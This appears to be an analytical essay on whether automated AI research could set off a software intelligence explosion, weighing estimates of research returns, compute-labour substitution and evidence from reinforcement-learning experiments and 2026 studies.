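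Whether returns diminish depends on how one measures capability. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description is right. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much more research a better system can do, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts show.

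### The threshold for acceleration

Economists have a simple model of this question, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI. Their paper reviews the evidence on a rapid, software-driven acceleration, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. If S is the quality of the software and R the amount of research effort, then

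growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here a is a constant, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold improvement in the software halves the growth rate the same research team can achieve. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero slows growth over time.

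Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Writing R = k × S gives

growth rate of S = a × k^λ × S^(λ − β)

When the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, because the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Growth fades when r is below 1.

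Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. The same calculation works for chips. From 1971 to 2014, chips went through about 21.5 Moore's law doublings while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so r was roughly 5.

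Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns is thus well above the threshold. Chips did not set off an explosion, because they could not do the semiconductor industry's research by themselves. The figure is too high to compare with software research alone, since it counts spending on equipment as well as labour, and software researchers with fixed hardware could increase only their labour. But the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays above 1.

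The step from S to R is also less certain than the algebra suggests. Software that needs less computing power to run allows proportionally more copies of an AI researcher, but software that needs less to train allows a smarter system instead, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that S and R are proportional, but they call this potentially questionable.

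### What r might be

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in November 2025. Ho and Whitfill studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had similarly concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

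Ho and Whitfill used research publications as a measure of effort and existing trends in software efficiency as a measure of output. For reinforcement learning, they used Dorner's trend in the amount of play that Atari agents need. As a hypothetical example, if the play needed for a given score halved every 12 months and the number of papers doubled every 18 months, r would be 18/12, or 1.5. The real calculation is less direct because each field has only an average growth rate, not a year-by-year record. They therefore started from a wide range of possible values of r and gave more weight to those that fit the trend.

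The results are therefore uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three fields. Only the last range, for language models, lies even narrowly above 1 throughout.

Another problem with the reinforcement-learning estimate is that it measures savings in play, but automated researchers would run on compute. BBF, for instance, matched DQN with 500 times less play but roughly five times as much arithmetic. That kind of increase in S would not let anyone run more AI researchers on existing chips. Measured in compute instead of play, progress at low data budgets would look much smaller and might even be negative.

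All three estimates share other weaknesses. Language models have borrowed ideas from image recognition, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind them. Chan and colleagues also point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some apparent software gains, especially those that work best at large scale, may have been possible only because of that growth, so r would be lower on fixed hardware. But the estimates of r could also be too low, because most ignore the software around a model and any training after the initial stage.

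Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is just below 1. Two reasonable measures of effort therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

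### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI fully automated the research and r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimate. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of today's progress would take around five weeks.

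If λ were instead below β by the same amount, each doubling would take 31% longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take about twelve and a half years. The uncertainty about r includes both of these very different outcomes.

Even if r is above 1, the 17-month figure depends on the individual exponents, which are harder to estimate than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is implausible because researchers duplicate work and some problems have to be solved in order. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but almost doubles the time until progress is ten times faster, to about 32 months.

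The ninth doubling in the original calculation would take only about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to achieve much of the improvement without training new models from scratch, for instance by repeatedly improving an existing one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines this limit mathematically. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Ord finds that this condition is harder to meet than recent economic models suggest, although growth can be faster than exponential without it.

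### Why fixed compute can set a ceiling

The calculation so far has counted only labour as research effort. AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and if the hardware is fixed, a much larger workforce has to share it. Whether this stops progress depends on how much thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time could design each experiment more carefully, or work out in advance which ideas will fail. But some ideas may be impossible to judge without a large training run.

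Economists represent the possibilities with the CES production function, which stands for "constant elasticity of substitution":

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is the labour of human and automated researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding much more of one helps little without more of the other.

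The ceiling follows from the formula. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. That leaves only the compute term, so F cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K. The table shows how much effective research effort would rise with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
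|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 (weaker complements) | 2.8 times | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times | About 250,000 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* likewise finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

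Even with this ceiling, progress could reach 30 times its current pace, and a year's worth would take about 12 days, at least until harder problems slowed it down. An elasticity of 0.5 would support the sceptics much more, because the pace could then at most double. Showing that compute and labour are complements is therefore not enough, since the limit depends on how strongly they complement each other.

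Past progress is some evidence against the lowest values for the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements, a shortage of whichever became relatively scarce should have nearly halted progress by now, which has not happened. This argument is less convincing if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, because those experiments have required more compute as the supply has grown.

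### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies. Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should buy a lot more of it per employee when wages rise relative to its price. In symbols,

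ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. The slope of this relationship is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes.

But a chip-hour may be the wrong unit. A lesson from an experiment on GPT-2 may be of little use for a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research compute as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning runs close to the size of the largest current models. If a company has four times as much compute for research but its largest training run has grown fivefold, it can run fewer such experiments than before.

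In this version, σ is −0.10. The economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions disagree because chip time became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A growing share suggests that compute is a substitute for labour if its price is falling, but a complement if its price is rising.

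Whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on how easily labour can replace compute. If the two are substitutes, the condition is still r > 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour counts only for its share of research effort, so r has to exceed 1 divided by that share. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r has to exceed 3, well above all their central estimates. If compute and labour are complements, growth can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if β is negative, meaning ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion too.

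Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough to settle the matter. If raw compute were the right measure, as the optimistic estimate assumes, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation should not change the result much, but it changes it completely. The pessimistic estimate uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, but the calculation needs to measure that number. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which probably explains part of the close fit.

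Epoch AI's Josh You instead estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, though he defines the categories differently. A different ratio between the two would leave the estimates of σ unchanged if it stayed constant, but could overturn them if it changed over the years.

### Can small experiments find large improvements?

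The disagreement is about whether researchers can recognise a good idea in a small experiment. Atari games are a useful test case because full tests take a lot of computing power by academic standards, and many alternatives need less.

In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2021), Johan Obando-Ceron and Pablo Samuel Castro estimated the computing time needed to show that Rainbow worked. Each training run on one game took about five days on a P100 GPU, so five runs on each of 57 games took 1,425 GPU-days, or 34,200 GPU-hours, not counting the tests that remove one component at a time. They repeated the main comparisons on tasks such as balancing a pole and on miniature versions of several Atari games, which need only a small fraction of the compute. The results were broadly the same as in the original study, so someone with an ordinary computer could have discovered that combining Rainbow's components was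 worthwhile.

Better software has also reduced the computing time needed for full tests. PQN plays 200 million frames in about an hour on an A100, so 57 games with five runs each would take around 285 GPU-hours. That is 120 times fewer than for Rainbow, though on a much faster chip. If the test stays the same, better methods reduce the compute needed to find further methods, so compute limits research less over time. Language model research may not benefit in the same way, because developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models, and experiments near the frontier grow along with them.

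*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) gives a reason to distrust tests that use little computing power. Many researchers who designed agents for two hours of play compared them with the agents that performed best at 200 million frames, assuming that the same agents would be strongest in both settings. Korkmaz ran seven older methods under the Atari 100k rules and found that this assumption was wrong.

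The dueling network, a 2016 variant of DQN, estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action improves on it. The distributional methods outperform it with 200 million frames of play, but with two hours of play its median human-normalized score was 23%, compared with 9% for C51, the first distributional method, and 8% and 5% for two more elaborate successors, QR-DQN and IQN. The ranking depends partly on the choice of average, since C51's mean score in the two-hour test was 31%, slightly above the dueling network's 29%.

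Korkmaz also explains how such a reversal can happen in a simplified mathematical setting. In the hardest cases, an agent's total shortfall compared with perfect play grows roughly as

d × √K + √d × I × K

where K is the number of games played, d is the size of the model and I is the error that remains because the model is too simple. The left-hand term is the cost of learning, which is higher for a large model. The right-hand term is the cost of simplicity, which comes to dominate in long runs. Suppose a large model has d = 400 and I = 0.0005, and a small one has d = 100 and I = 0.01. After a million games the shortfalls are about 410,000 and 200,000, so the small model is ahead. After 100 million games they are about 5 million and 11 million, and the large model has overtaken it. The formula applies to much simpler learners than neural networks, but the same trade-off is plausible for them.

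A poor choice of baseline can also create apparent progress. DrQ, an agent for short runs, is a dueling network that also trains on varied copies of its training images. Its designers reported an 82% improvement over a version of Rainbow that van Hasselt and colleagues had retuned. Korkmaz finds an improvement of only 11% over the plain dueling network, and a later reproduction of DrQ scored below that network.

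These findings are consistent with *Revisiting Rainbow*, which made the tasks smaller but still let agents learn them properly. Atari 100k keeps the full games and cuts the practice short. It may be safe to test ideas on easier problems but not to stop the tests early. Some ideas still work under both kinds of change. The Impala network helps BBF with two hours of play and BTR with 200 million frames, and Muon works on very large language models as well as the tiny one it was first tested on. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM disappears in small enough tests.

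A third approach is to let a computer search for the learning rule. DeepMind's DiscoRL, described in *Nature* in 2025, used many agents playing different games and a separate network that determined how they learned from their experience. The system adjusted this network to improve the agents' scores. The resulting rule outperformed the published hand-designed rules on Atari and also did well on several tests that were not used in the search.

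The search took 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours, which is about 65,500 core-hours or, with two cores per chip, about 33,000 chip-hours. That is close to the 34,200 GPU-hours for Rainbow, but a TPUv3 is several times faster than the P100s used for Rainbow. A large company could easily supply this much compute, so compute alone would not stop it from discovering learning rules for Atari. But DiscoRL replaced human thought with compute, while the sceptics' objection is about replacing compute with human thought. The search offers little evidence that more thought could have done that.

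### Assessments from 2026

Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute mixed and want more data before drawing a conclusion. They accept that an explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and that further research might improve these predictions.

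The potential workforce of AI researchers, at least, would be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to eight hours, so those chips could in principle do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than current ones. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low figure might mean a thousandfold increase. In the table above, an increase of that size makes research twice as effective at an elasticity of 0.5 and 266 times as effective at an elasticity of 2.

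Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They do not try to settle the right value of σ. They ask how much research improves when AI systems become slightly more capable, and multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so this is 1.
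- **The response of capability to efficiency.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Efficiency that is 1% better adds about 0.065 points.
- **The response of research to capability**, meaning the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises effective research effort.

Progress can accelerate without more people or chips if the product is greater than 1. If the first two quantities are 1 and 6.5 (the response to a 100% change on a logarithmic scale), one extra point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet this condition.

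Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close current systems are to the threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 staff at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain compounds at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require a roughly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

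Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough, though they appear to be strengthening. Even the 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Speeding up human tasks also does not speed up the experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than those tasks do.

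The conclusion depends heavily on the yearly gain in software efficiency, for which the previous section reported estimates from 1.6-fold to 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain. If the gain is actually 1.6-fold and research effort still triples each year, the threshold rises from 15% to 36% per point. With Ho's best guess of tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's reported productivity gain would already be enough.

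The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold. There is some evidence that AI's contribution is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But that measures how much the company uses AI, not how much its research gains from it.

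Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary burst of progress. AI systems may be good at improving the parts of training where they can quickly check the result, such as the code that keeps chips busy, but these gains have a fixed limit. Improvements that work only at large scale create another limit. In an extreme illustration by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms increase capability only until they have got all they can from the available training compute, and after that only more chips help.

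In a note for METR (2026) about this work, two of the co-authors write that they find none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numbers a loose first draft. The most uncertain quantity is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as AI systems improve. Estimating it would require knowing how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and the companies have published almost nothing about the last of these.
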